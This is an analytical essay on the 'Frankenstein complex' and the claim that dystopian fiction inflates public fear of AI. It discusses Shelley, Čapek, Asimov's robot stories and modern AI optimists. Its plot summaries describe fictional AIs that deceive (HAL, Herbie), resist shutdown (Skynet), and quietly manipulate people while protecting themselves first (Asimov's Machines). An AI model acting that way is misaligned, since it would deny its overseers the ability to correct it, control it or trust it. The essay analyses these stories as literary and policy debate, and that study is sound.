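# The Frankenstein complex and the claim that fiction inflates fear of AI

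## The charge, its rival and what each would need to prove

The Frankenstein complex is an irrational fear that robots or other artificial minds will turn on their makers. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the term in the 1940s, and people now use the idea in arguments about real artificial intelligence (AI). AI optimists often say that films such as *The Terminator* (1984) have made the public too afraid of the technology. TechSpot quoted Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calling the "science fiction narrative" about the end of the world unhelpful to society and governments. Other critics agree that the films mislead people, but think they make people fear the wrong things and perhaps worry too little about the right ones. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, suggests that the *Terminator* picture of AI may hide harder questions about the technology.

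Optimists make the inflation claim, which is that dystopian fiction makes the public more afraid of AI than the facts warrant. Dystopian fiction means stories in which AI makes the world, or the characters' lives, much worse. The misdirection claim is that fiction changes which AI dangers people fear, whether or not it changes how much they fear. Both claims need more proof than their supporters usually admit, though either can sound like common sense to someone who has seen the films.

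### The stories behind the dispute

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818) gave the complex its name. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, works out how to give life to dead matter. He spends nearly two years building a man about eight feet tall from parts he collects in charnel houses, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. When the creature opens his eyes one November night, Victor runs out of the room in disgust. The creature comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again.

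Left to himself, the creature lives on berries and learns about fire by burning his hand. Villagers stone him. He hides beside a cottage and learns language by watching the family inside, until they too reject him. He pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and a man who comes upon them shoots him. He then vows revenge on all mankind, but his first murder starts as an attempt to find company. Near Geneva he seizes a small boy, hoping that a child so young has not yet learned to hate ugliness. When the boy screams and says his father is named Frankenstein, the creature strangles him. He later tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

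The creature asks Victor for a mate and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but tears the half-finished female to pieces because he now fears that she might be worse than the first, that she might refuse to honour a bargain struck before she existed, and that the pair might have children, "a race of devils" who could endanger the whole human species. In revenge the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride. Victor pursues him across the ice and dies in the far north, and the creature goes off to burn himself to death.

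In *Frankenstein*, nearly everyone who sees the creature fears him before he has hurt anybody, and by his own account their treatment of him made him violent. Their fear is unreasoning, whereas Victor destroys the creature's mate out of a reasoned fear, a fairly careful guess about what an untested being might do. Shelley never reveals whether he was right.

The version most people know is simpler. According to an essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University, Hollywood added the demented assistant, the criminal brain, the random rampage and the reassuring death of the monster at the end to Shelley's story. The films, of which Boris Karloff's are the best known, encourage audiences to see the creature as evil from the start, so the maker's neglect is lost. Everyday speech has kept a little more of it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* says the phrase commonly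 means a monster that turns on its irresponsible creator, though plenty of people also think Frankenstein is the monster's name.

A century after Shelley, the Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the plot an industrial setting in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), named after a company, Rossum's Universal Robots. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. An island factory produces them by the thousand, without any human trait that does not help them work, and sells them worldwide, and governments also use them as soldiers. A visitor named Helena, who wants robots to have equal standing with people, gets the factory's chief physiologist to make several hundred of them more human. One of these starts a revolt, and the robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands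 as they do. At the end, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sees them as a new Adam and Eve.

In earlier stories, artificial people did damage only on a small scale. According to *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), an essay in The New Atlantis, Čapek seems to have been the first writer to treat robots as an extension of the Industrial Revolution, with a similarly wide reach. His play *R.U.R.* also contains a slower disaster. Before the robots attack, women have stopped having children, and Alquist blames a life in which nobody has any work left to do. The play could therefore make audiences afraid of armed robots or of a world that no longer needs people.

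Two later machines often come up in arguments about AI. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has orders to give the astronauts accurate information but also to hide their mission's purpose from them, and it kills all but one of them. Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware, and when frightened humans try to shut it down, it launches a nuclear war.

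### Four steps from fiction to excessive fear

The inflation claim is easy to state in one breath, which hides how much it needs. Four things have to be true.

1. Fiction about AI is mostly dystopian.
2. Watching or reading it makes people more afraid of AI.
3. Public fear of AI therefore follows the fiction.
4. That fear exceeds what the facts warrant.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, so doubts about them compound. Someone who thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the steps before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows that four plausible steps don't necessarily make a very plausible argument.

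Step 1 is about supply. If friendly machines are as common in fiction as murderous ones, the typical mix of films and novels might leave people no more afraid than before. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points to friendly robots in Eando Binder's story "I, Robot", from January 1939, and in several earlier tales. But a count of titles and a count of viewers could give different answers, because a few dark films with enormous audiences might matter more than many gentle novels. Some works are also hard to classify. *R.U.R.* wipes out humanity, yet Čapek thought of it as partly a comedy, with a hopeful ending, and was disappointed that critics found it so bleak. The inflation claim probably depends least on this step, because a minority of dark stories might still increase fear if they affected people more strongly than the cheerful ones did.

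Step 2 is about cause and effect in individual people, and the rest of the argument depends on it. A frightening film need not leave a lasting fear of the thing in it. Viewers may discount what they know to be made up, or enjoy the fright and forget it. A Hollywood ending in which the monster dies may even leave them calmer. Anyone defending this step also has to say how long the effect lasts, since being jumpy for an evening is different from holding a settled opinion about a technology.

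The "therefore" in step 3 is a large jump. Even if a film makes each viewer slightly more afraid, public fear might depend mostly on other things, such as news reports, worries about work, distrust of large companies or people's own experience of using AI. The effect of fiction would then be real but too small to explain much. For step 3 to hold, differences in fear between countries, generations and decades should at least roughly match differences in the fiction people see, after allowing for other differences between them. A defender could claim only that films add something to public fear, which is easier to support than the claim that they drive it, but gives less reason to blame films.

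Step 4 is different because no fact about audiences can establish it. It requires an independent estimate of how dangerous AI is, to compare with the fear. Without one, a finding that films make people more afraid could mean that they raised fear from too low to about right. Optimists sometimes assert this step on its own. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang called the prospect of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". He was saying that the fear is false, which, whether or not he is right, isn't evidence of where the fear came from.

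If step 2 or step 3 fails, the public may still be too afraid of AI, but for reasons that have little to do with films. If step 4 fails, fiction may well be shaping public fear, but there is no reason to object to how much fear there is.

### How much people fear and what they fear

Two people answering a survey about AI might both rate their fear at 7 out of 10, one thinking of killer robots and the other of losing a job. Their scores would be identical, but they would want different laws and be reassured by different news. A ban on autonomous weapons, for example, would not help the person worried about work.

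Fiction could change how much people fear AI without changing what they fear about it, or the reverse. To distinguish the two claims, suppose for illustration that the facts warrant a fear of 5 out of 10. A person whose fear is exactly 5, and who worries about work, then watches a great many films about AI. If the films are the only thing that changes, there are four simple outcomes.

| Fear after the films | Inflation claim | Misdirection claim |
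|---|---|---|
| 8, about killer robots | True | True |
| 8, about losing a job | True | False |
| 5, about killer robots | False | True |
| 5, about losing a job | False | False |

A debate about "too much fear" tends to miss the third row, where asking people only how afraid they are would show no change. The second row is less natural for *The Terminator*, though a film about mass unemployment could have that effect. The rows are simplified, since people may fear several things at once. A film could add a fear of robots to an existing worry about work, raising the total without displacing anything.

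Some people reject Hollywood's picture of the danger but take the danger itself very seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on how to make AI "friendly", wrote in 2001 that the idea of a resentful machine rebellion was silly and belonged to Hollywood. In the same passage, which The New Atlantis quotes, he allows that an AI might try to exterminate humanity. Someone with that view can fully accept the misdirection claim and still see no reason to think the public is too afraid.

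Supporters of the misdirection claim have to show that fiction dwells on some dangers more than others, and that exposure to it changes which dangers people have in mind. That would be enough for the claim as defined, but most of them also mean it as a criticism. To support the criticism, they have to show that the dangers people pick up from films deserve less attention than the ones they overlook, and that the films cause the overlooking. If a person who starts to worry about Skynet still worries just as much about AI's effect on work, the films have added a worry without displacing the old one. The misdirection claim is easier to defend in one respect, because it doesn't depend on whether the public's total fear is too high. But ranking dangers is still a judgement about the real world, and people who know a good deal about AI disagree about the ranking.

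### Whether the fear came first

Both claims assume that fiction influences the public. The influence could also run mostly the other way, with writers and studios expressing fears that people already have. Asimov himself thought that *Frankenstein* had an enormous hold on the popular imagination partly because it put a deep-seated fear of dangerous knowledge into words, as the Aberystwyth University essay explains. The same fear appears in Genesis, where God forbids the fruit of the tree of knowledge, and in the Greek myth of Prometheus, who brought fire to mankind against the will of Zeus. Čapek's first audiences had just lived through an industrial war and were probably uneasy about mass production before they saw his play.

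If this is the main explanation, step 2 fails, or nearly does, but we would still see much of what the inflation claim predicts. Frightened people buy tickets to frightening films, studios notice and make more of them, and fear and dystopian fiction rise together. A correlation between the two is therefore weak evidence that the fiction causes the fear. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning people to watch a film or not, then comparing how much they say they fear AI. Researchers could also check whether public fear changes before or after the fiction does.

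The three possibilities can also mix. A person might arrive at the cinema with a vague unease about AI, say 6 out of 10, and leave just as uneasy but now thinking of Skynet. The film would have both expressed an existing fear and given it an object. Even if the public's unease about AI is older than any of the films, it could still be larger than the facts warrant. Optimists would then be right about step 4 but wrong to blame Hollywood.

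## Asimov's term and what his stories do with it

Isaac Asimov first used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" in "Little Lost Robot", a story in the March 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Wiktionary's entry for the phrase cites page 116, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names the same story. People often wrongly credit the phrase to Asimov's introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), where he mentions that he had already used it in some of his stories. The earlier date matters because the phrase was a put-down in 1947. A company mathematician says it to the company's expert on robot behaviour, who looks more right than he does by the end of the story.

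### An accusation on an asteroid

The story, which Asimov reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), takes place on a station where physicists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. Their robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules built into nearly all of Asimov's robots. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

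The part about inaction causes trouble because the physicists sometimes work briefly in weak gamma radiation. It does them no harm, but the robots keep rushing in to save them and ruining their own brains. So the government gets the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, to supply a few robots without that part of the Law. These robots still may not harm a person, but they don't have to step in when something else is about to.

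One of them, Nestor 10, pesters a tired physicist, who swears at it and tells it to go lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical robots on a cargo ship. The general in charge sends for Susan Calvin, the company's chief robopsychologist, and Peter Bogert, its mathematical director.

Calvin is appalled to learn about the altered robots, which nobody had told her about. She argues that robots are stronger than people and in some ways cleverer, that any mind resents taking orders from an inferior, and that only the First Law stops a robot from acting on its resentment. Bogert is amused and tells her that "this Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification", since it is the reason for having a First Law at all, but that the company has only modified the Law.

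Bogert has his own reasons for wanting everyone to stay calm. He hopes to become the company's permanent director, and Calvin wants to destroy all sixty-three robots, which cost thirty thousand dollars each. He tells the general that Calvin has paranoid tendencies. When his own calculations show a very small chance that an altered robot will break down, he refuses to let her see them.

Calvin's fears mostly prove justified. She warns that an altered robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. This doesn't happen. She also predicts that wounded pride might overpower what is left of the First Law, and it nearly does. When she tricks Nestor 10 into giving itself away, it comes at her, muttering that no master must find it, and forces her to the ground before a burst of gamma rays knocks it out. Afterwards she says that it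 was trying to attack her, but what remained of the Law was holding it back. The general agrees to destroy the other altered robots.

Calvin is an odd person to accuse of fearing robots. Elsewhere in the book she calls them "a cleaner, better breed than we are" and tells a journalist that his prejudice against them is unreasoning. In "Little Lost Robot" she worries about a single change to one model, and she can explain why.

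The public in the story fears robots too. The government has always assured critics that every robot has an unbreakable First Law. That is no longer true, so officials threaten Calvin with prison if she reveals it and invent a cover story for the cargo ship's delay. Someone on Earth who distrusted the official promise without knowing why would have been right, even if the fear was unreasoning.

### What the phrase refers to

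Asimov used the phrase for decades, though not always for the same thing. In the stories it usually means the public's fear of robots, which the company U.S. Robots wants to dispel. In "Feminine Intuition", collected in *The Complete Robot* (1982), a meteorite destroys a plane carrying a robot that had worked out which nearby stars probably have habitable planets. Bogert mourns the lost chance to overcome "the damned Frankenstein complex" and give the company an unbeatable public image.

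Keith Harriman, a later research director at the same company, comes closest to a definition in "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974). He describes the complex as a gut fear that any artificial man will turn on its creator, then immediately adds that people fear robots may replace them. A person could easily have one of these fears without the other. A 1992 medical dictionary quoted by Wiktionary includes only the fear of replacement and applies it to physicians.

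Asimov says that he started reading science fiction in the 1930s and quickly grew tired of the plot in which a robot destroys its maker. His boredom is evidence that magazines often printed such stories, but not that anyone believed them, since plenty of people read ghost stories without being afraid of ghosts.

Asimov also applied the phrase to real people. In later non-fiction he described the complex as an unreasoning human fear of robots, and in 1981 he claimed that his stories had "self-consciously combated" it since 1939. A year later he recalled the humbler aim of selling stories to magazines to help pay his college tuition. In 1947 he had no surveys to go on. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), by the roboticist Robin Murphy, says that whether people really have the complex is endlessly debated, although robotics researchers have since designed a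 questionnaire to measure it. The inflation claim depends on the public really having the complex, and Asimov offered the least evidence for that sense of the term.

### Where Asimov thought the fear came from

On the whole, Asimov doesn't blame films and novels for the fear. In the 1964 introduction, he treats the fear of dangerous knowledge behind *Frankenstein* as older than the novel, and calls Victor another Faust, after the legendary seeker of forbidden knowledge. He thought this fear took a religious form in Mary Shelley's day. Science might bring dead matter to life, but only God could make a soul, so a human maker could at best produce an intelligence without one, and deserved punishment for trying.

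He then gives a short history that attributes the fear's rise and fall mainly to real events. Faith in progress weakened the fear during the nineteenth century. The First World War brought it back, because science had supplied the poison gas and the aircraft that bombed targets far behind the lines. After the war, the evil or foolish scientist became a stock character in science fiction. In his account, stories mainly influenced other stories. Magazine writers of the 1920s copied the fates of Frankenstein and of Rossum, the inventor in *R.U.R.*, until there seemed to be only one robot plot.

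His characters don't blame fiction either. In *I, Robot*, Calvin remembers trade unions that opposed robots as competition for jobs and religious groups that objected out of superstition. Harriman attributes the distrust mostly to superstition but admits that anti-robot agitators have also found some real difficulties. Asimov comes closest to blaming the media in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), with a passing remark that Sunday newspaper supplements portray the world's great computers as super-brains.

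Asimov may also have misjudged Mary Shelley's novel. Stableford (1995), in *Frankenstein and the Origins of Science Fiction*, agrees that Asimov's optimism was a deliberate answer to what Stableford calls a "Frankenstein syndrome", but doubts that Shelley meant to attack science. Her subtitle compares Victor to Prometheus, who was a hero to her husband, the poet Percy Shelley. She had agreed to write a horror story and started from a nightmare in which a maker first faces what he has made. Stableford thinks she made Victor a scientist because supernatural horror had become stale. The rest of the plot had to fit the nightmare, so Victor's experiment was bound to end badly whatever she thought of science.

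Stableford admits that the book still looks like a warning to scientists. If he is right about how that happened, many readers found a moral in it that Shelley had not planned. They may already have had the fear, as Asimov supposed, or the horror of the scene may have been enough to suggest it. Stableford's evidence is about Shelley's intentions, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Adam Link and Robbie

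Other writers had created likeable robots before Asimov, so the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls his claim to have broken with the old plot of murderous robots "a trifle disingenuous". Abrahm and Kenter (1978), in *Tik-Tok and the Three Laws of Robotics*, point to Tik-Tok, a copper clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books who guards Dorothy and behaves as if he had the Three Laws, decades before Asimov wrote them. They still consider the creature that kills its maker the most influential theme in earlier fiction about artificial beings, so Asimov was complaining about a real pattern, though he exaggerated.

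By 1982 he was telling the history more generously. Asimov recalled that the robot stories of his youth came in two kinds, a large class he called Robot-as-Menace and a much smaller one he called Robot-as-Pathos, in which cruel humans mistreat lovable machines. He said that one of the second kind had particularly impressed him. This was Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), whose hero is a gentle robot called Adam Link. (Asimov's publisher later took the title for his own collection, against his wishes.)

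Binder made the link to Shelley explicit. As Robohub retells it, Adam cannot understand why people treat him badly until he finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and sees himself in the creature. This comes closer than anything in Asimov to the idea that a famous story makes people fear a harmless machine, though Adam may only be recognising in the book the cruelty he has met himself. Murphy says that Asimov coined "Frankenstein complex" in response to Binder. He may have, but the phrase appeared eight years after Binder's story, and when Asimov credited Binder in 1982 he was discussing lovable robots, not the term.

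Asimov began his first robot story, "Robbie", on 10 June 1939, and *Super Science Stories* published it in September 1940 under the title "Strange Playfellow". Robbie is a nursemaid who cannot speak. He plays hide-and-seek with a girl named Gloria and loves to hear her tell "Cinderella". Her mother wants him gone because, she says, he has no soul, nobody knows what he may be thinking, and some small part might come loose and send him berserk. She also thinks Gloria should be playing with other children. Gloria's father gives in and replaces Robbie with a collie, but Gloria misses Robbie. Her father then arranges a visit to a factory where Robbie is working. When Gloria runs in front of a moving vehicle to reach him, Robbie saves her life, and her mother relents.

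The rescue answers only one of the mother's two worries. Robbie turns out to be safe, but Gloria still prefers him to other children.

Asimov strengthened the theme of public fear when he revised the story for *I, Robot*. He added bad feeling among the neighbours. He also had the father cite the First Law, which did not exist in 1940, and call harm by a robot "a mathematical impossibility". In the same scene the father gives an involuntary nervous shiver.

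### A knife with a hilt

Asimov recalled that while writing "Robbie" he began to see robots as industrial products, neither menacing nor pathetic, which "matter-of-fact engineers" would build for particular jobs and fit with safety features. In 1964 he turned this into an argument. He concedes that knowledge is dangerous, but says that retreating from it would mean giving up what makes people human, so the sensible course is to use knowledge to guard against its own dangers. People already do this when they put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs, insulation on wiring and safety valves on pressure cookers. He sees a robot as one more artifact, no more sacrilegious to make than a knife. If engineers ever build machines that can think, he argues, they will have designed how those machines think, and they will surely design safeguards too. He allows that the safeguards may not be perfect, but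 suggests that nothing is.

The Three Laws are the safeguard Asimov gives his robots. Abrahm and Kenter trace how he arrived at them. In "Robbie" the father says only that the robot can't help being faithful and kind, because its makers built it that way. "Liar!" (1941) has a formal rule against harming people, and "Runaround" (1942) sets out all three Laws. The Laws are ranked. A robot will refuse an order to kill, because the First Law outranks obedience, and will destroy itself to save a stranger, because its own survival comes last. The Laws are also built into the robot's brain, so it can't choose to ignore them.

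This is a strong reply to the old plot, because no competent engineer would work as carelessly as Victor Frankenstein. But the comparison with a knife depends on conditions that Asimov repeatedly removes in his own plots.

One condition is that the people who make and buy robots want to keep the safeguard. In "Little Lost Robot," the manufacturer removes part of the safeguard after the customer, who finds it inconvenient, offers a fortune and threatens new laws against robots.

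Another is that the safeguard works in a way its designers can foresee. Unlike a hilt, a robot has to decide what counts as harm. In "Liar!" an accident of manufacture produces Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie knows that the truth often hurts people and that the First Law makes no exception for hurt feelings. So he falsely tells Calvin that the colleague she loves is in love with her, and falsely tells Bogert that his boss has resigned. When they find out, Calvin forces Herbie to see that he will hurt somebody whether he speaks or stays silent, and the contradiction destroys his mind. Herbie never breaks the First Law, but he applies it to a kind of harm its designers had not foreseen.

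### When the robots obey

"Liar!" ends with one broken robot and some embarrassed scientists. In "The Evitable Conflict" Asimov applies the same kind of reasoning to the whole world. Four computers, the Machines, run the economies of the Earth's four regions, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. Then small faults appear. World Steel produces twenty thousand tons too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain does badly. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks Calvin for help. He suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike the Machines, is ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the group.

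Calvin works out that nothing has gone wrong. The Machines serve humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law has become a rule against harming humanity. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than anything else, so they protect themselves first. They know which executives tend to disobey, and they adjust their advice so that the disobedience still produces the result they want. They cause the supposed faults to move members of the Society out of positions of influence, as gently as they can. They won't explain this because it would hurt people's pride.

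Byerley protests that the Society must then be right, and that mankind has lost any say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had any, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. Byerley finds this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. His horror is somewhat odd, since Calvin believes he is a robot passing as a man.

This plot poses a problem for the artifact argument. Asimov later based that argument on human engineers designing the robot's thinking, but the Machines came from ten rounds in which each brain helped calculate a more complicated one, and humans can no longer check them. Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess. She trusts the Machines because she trusts the First Law, but nobody can examine how they interpret it.

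The plot of "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" depends on the meaning of the word "human". U.S. Robots is close to ruin because people still refuse to have robots on Earth. They reasonably object that the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey human beings, would make it obey a child, a criminal or a well-meaning fool. Harriman responds with a new model that learns to judge people by qualities such as age, intelligence and social responsibility. He asks one of these robots, George Ten, to find a way to make people accept robots, and lets it discuss the problem with an earlier model, George Nine.

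They plan to begin with machines that nobody could fear. The company builds a five-inch robot bird that eats fruit flies and does so little that it does not need the Three Laws. Robot bees and worms can follow. Harriman expects that once people are used to these, they will accept robots in human form. The government is delighted, and the company puts the two Georges into storage.

The robots keep thinking there. According to TV Tropes' summary of the ending, they cannot judge who is human by outward appearance, so they conclude that they are human themselves, and superior to people of flesh and blood. They have not broken any of the Laws, but robots that reason this way would put one another's safety and orders ahead of ours. The scheme to cure the Frankenstein complex would then remove people's fear of robots, which was the only thing keeping such robots off the Earth.

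### Do the stories confirm the fear?

In his 1980 essay "The Frankenstein Complex and Asimov's Robots", the critic Gorman Beauchamp argues that the stories confirm the fear Asimov wanted them to dispel. The plots give him a good deal of support, since the people who distrust robots repeatedly turn out to have a point, and the experts who reassure them are mistaken or hiding something. The Society for Humanity is right that people are no longer in charge, and the public in "Little Lost Robot" is wrong to believe that every robot has the full First Law. Asimov conceded part of the case in his introduction to "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him", where he says that he kept strictly to the Three Laws and that the result is clearly a Robot-as-Menace story.

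The best defence of Asimov starts from his promise that no robot of his would "turn stupidly on his creator for no purpose" except to punish the creator for wanting knowledge. He never said that robots would be perfectly safe, and these stories are consistent with what he did promise. Nestor 10, Herbie, the Machines and the two Georges all act for reasons that a careful reader can trace to something people built, ordered or left vague. Even the Georges' conclusion may be more than a malfunction. Googe (2017) argues that Asimov's robots can take a serious part in the debate about who counts as a person, and George Ten was told to judge people by qualities other than their looks.

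A defender can also point out that stories need trouble. In an early test in "Little Lost Robot", a weight falls towards a seated man ten times, and each time the sixty-two ordinary robots leap forward to save him. Robots normally behave this way under the Laws, but that doesn't make a plot. Asimov's fiction includes failures because they make good puzzles, so counting them tells us very little about how often such safeguards would fail. The successes, such as Robbie saving Gloria, are also Asimov's choices and call for the same caution.

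The Machines are the hardest case for both sides. They do not turn on their makers, and they leave almost everyone better off. According to Harriman, they later shut themselves down because they decided that humanity's dependence on them was also a harm. The Laws therefore led them both to take power and to give it up. But they made both decisions without asking people, and Harriman complains that the shutdown only made the Frankenstein complex worse.

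On balance, the defence works against the fear Asimov described but not against a broader one. The stories give readers good reason to stop expecting a resentful monster to go on a rampage, and some reason to start worrying about machines that follow their rules to conclusions nobody intended. Readers may therefore fear something different without being less afraid overall.

Asimov doesn't seem to have settled the matter for himself. In *The Complete Robot* he placed "... That Thou Art Mindful of Him" next to "The Bicentennial Man", his favourite among his robot stories, and described both as attempts to see how robotics might end. In "The Bicentennial Man", a robot named Andrew spends much of his long life trying to become legally human. Although nobody has any good reason to fear him, lawmakers keep refusing out of a dislike they won't admit to, and he finally arranges his own death to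 win them over.

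## How AI optimists use the idea today

In 2007, the computer scientist Lee McCauley used Asimov's phrase "Frankenstein complex" to describe the public's fear of human technology that enters territory usually reserved for God, which he saw as a problem for people who build real robots. He thought the fear was old and unfounded, and he asked AI researchers to help calm it. His journal article from that year, *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics*, cites Mary Shelley's novel and critics who call Asimov's Laws unethical.

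McCauley complained that several people had made their names partly by fanning the fear. He was therefore blaming public figures at least as much as novels or films, and later optimists often do the same. When they bring up science fiction, they may mean any of three things:

- Fiction frightened the public.
- Fiction shaped the experts who warn about AI.
- The warnings are "science fiction", meaning that they are far-fetched.

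Only the statement about the public is a claim that fiction inflates fear of AI. Fiction could have shaped the experts' views even if no film had ever changed an ordinary viewer's mind. And calling a warning science fiction may just mean that it is far-fetched, as when someone calls a tax plan a fairy tale.

### Films and the frightened public

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wants innovators to be free to experiment without permission, makes the fullest case that fiction inflates fear of AI. In *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022), he argues that relentlessly dystopian novels, films and television shows are strongly shaping what the public and politicians think about AI, and that "we are worse off for it".

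Much of his evidence is a list of sixteen films and shows that he chose himself, from *2001* to *Westworld*. The list includes *WALL-E*, whose hero is an endearing robot. He also names friendlier machines, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the talking car in *Knight Rider*, and concludes that negative portrayals far outnumber them. He may be right, but he gives no count of either kind.

Thierer offers less evidence on whether the films frighten anyone. He quotes John Jordan, a business professor, who writes that fictional robots cause far more fear and uncertainty than real ones, which people often find "underwhelming". Thierer takes this as a sign that the fear is out of proportion. It could also be a sign that fictional robots frighten people without making them afraid of real ones.

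Thierer considers an old defence of frightening stories, Aristotle's idea that tragedy purges the audience of pity and fear. He replies that modern science fiction keeps adding to the dread, but this is the claim he needs to prove, and he cites no research on audiences to support it.

His examples work better as evidence that fiction supplies the words and images people use in arguments. He recalls years of friendly debate with the philosopher Michael Sacasas about the "Borg Complex". Sacasas named it after the cyborgs in *Star Trek* and applied it to writers who treat resistance to technology as futile. Borrowing the name doesn't show that *Star Trek* made either scholar more afraid.

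Thierer also says the stories draw attention away from duller questions, such as how to make drones and driverless cars safer, how accurate medical and financial algorithms are, and how open governments are about their use of AI. He doesn't separate this misdirection claim from the claim that the stories inflate fear.

Two years later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) wrote in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that news coverage often fuels panic about AI. This can fit with blaming fiction, because Thierer also thinks popular culture affects how journalists write about robots. But if news coverage would frighten people even without the influence of films, films account for less of the fear.

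Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people interact with robots, says her colleagues in robotics complain of alarmist news reports about their work, each with a picture of the Terminator. In *The New Breed*, first published in 2021, Darling (2022) makes a narrower claim than Thierer, objecting that mainstream Western science fiction keeps comparing robots to humans. She believes the comparison "stokes an exaggerated fear of losing human work", confuses people about what machines can do and causes moral panic about people's attachment to robots. She would rather compare robots to animals, which have ploughed fields and carried messages for thousands of years without replacing us.

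This is an inflation claim, although the fear is mostly about work, which *The Terminator* barely touches. Darling's main worry is that people who expect robots to replace workers will treat it as inevitable and stop noticing that they can choose how to design and use the machines. The amount of fear concerns her less.

In *Humans and Robots*, an excerpt from the book, Darling says that Westerners easily accept the story of a robot takeover because most of their mainstream films about robots tell it. She also cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 77 per cent of Americans expected robots and AI to be able to do many human jobs within their lifetimes. People can make that forecast without being afraid, and they didn't need films to make it. A widely promoted Oxford study from 2013, which Darling mentions, had already put almost half of American employment at high risk of automation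 within ten to twenty years.

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who led the team behind an early web browser, traces the fear much further back. In June 2023 he published a long essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that he was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes the central passage, in which Andreessen says the fear that our own technology will destroy us is "deeply coded into our culture". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator.

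He offers no evidence for this. The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" to read, which he says replaces detailed notes and citations. His examples are also mismatched. Prometheus is a figure from myth, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built real weapons, the first atomic bombs. *The Myth of Prometheus Is Not a Cautionary Tale* calls Andreessen's reading of the myth completely wrong. Percy Shelley, for one, saw Prometheus as a hero.

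Andreessen says that every important new technology, including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic that inflates a possibly legitimate concern into hysteria. If people panicked about electric lighting without decades of films about its dangers, they might also panic about AI without *The Terminator*. Andreessen could answer that the stories have made this panic worse than the earlier ones, but he would then have to compare the panics.

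Others claim more casually that fiction inflates fear of AI. The Milken Institute's *Fear of the Machine?*, an essay by writers who work in finance and genetics, describes literary and cinematic visions of the future as "almost exclusively dystopian". One of its two examples, *The Road*, is about environmental collapse. The writers then offer an impression, rather than a finding, that many of us seem stuck watching reruns of *The Terminator*.

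James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Thierer for his newsletter, is more careful about cause and effect. He writes in *Future Schlock* that since the early 1970s Hollywood has "both reflected and encouraged" a gloomy view of the future. If so, anyone who wants to blame Hollywood has to work out how much of the gloom it added. AI is also only part of the gloom he describes, which includes worries about rising temperatures and inequality.

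### Fiction and the experts who warn

Some writers focus on the people giving the warnings. In an essay on the website Brewminate, a scholar of posthumanism (the study of how humans and technology might merge) notes that industry leaders and scientists have expressed misgivings about AI, and wonders whether AI's critics "have been unduly influenced by popular culture". That is a fair question, but answering it would require evidence about those particular people.

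*Skynet on the Brain* combines this idea with the inflation claim. It attributes a large share of the panic over unregulated AI to a two-hundred-year-old story and to a film that most people who invoke it saw before adulthood. As evidence, it cites the language of people who say we are building a god we can't control, and a newspaper's habit of illustrating sober articles on testing standards with a red-eyed chrome skull.

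This shows where people get their images of dangerous AI, but their worry may have a different source. A doctor can call an aneurysm a time bomb and still base the diagnosis on medical knowledge. Some people who fear AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, reject Hollywood's version of the danger.

A better test would compare experts who warn about AI with experts who don't. If the worried experts had read much more dystopian fiction when they were young, that would be some evidence that fiction inflates fear, although worried people may also be drawn to gloomy books. Growing up with science fiction in general won't distinguish the two groups, because many optimists did too. Huang says he and his colleagues did.

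*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* directs the same criticism at the optimists. Its title refers to an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the world's telephone network wakes up. The article argues that supposedly serious talk about the future of technology consists largely of old science-fiction ideas. For instance, it says people judge humanoid robots by how well they would suit the cover of an old magazine instead of by whether the engineering makes sense. Andreessen's manifesto gives this criticism some support, since one of its patron saints is John Galt, the inventor who leads a strike of the talented in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

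If the influence of fiction discredits a warning about AI, it should also discredit an optimistic forecast. People who make this argument about experts usually apply it only to warnings.

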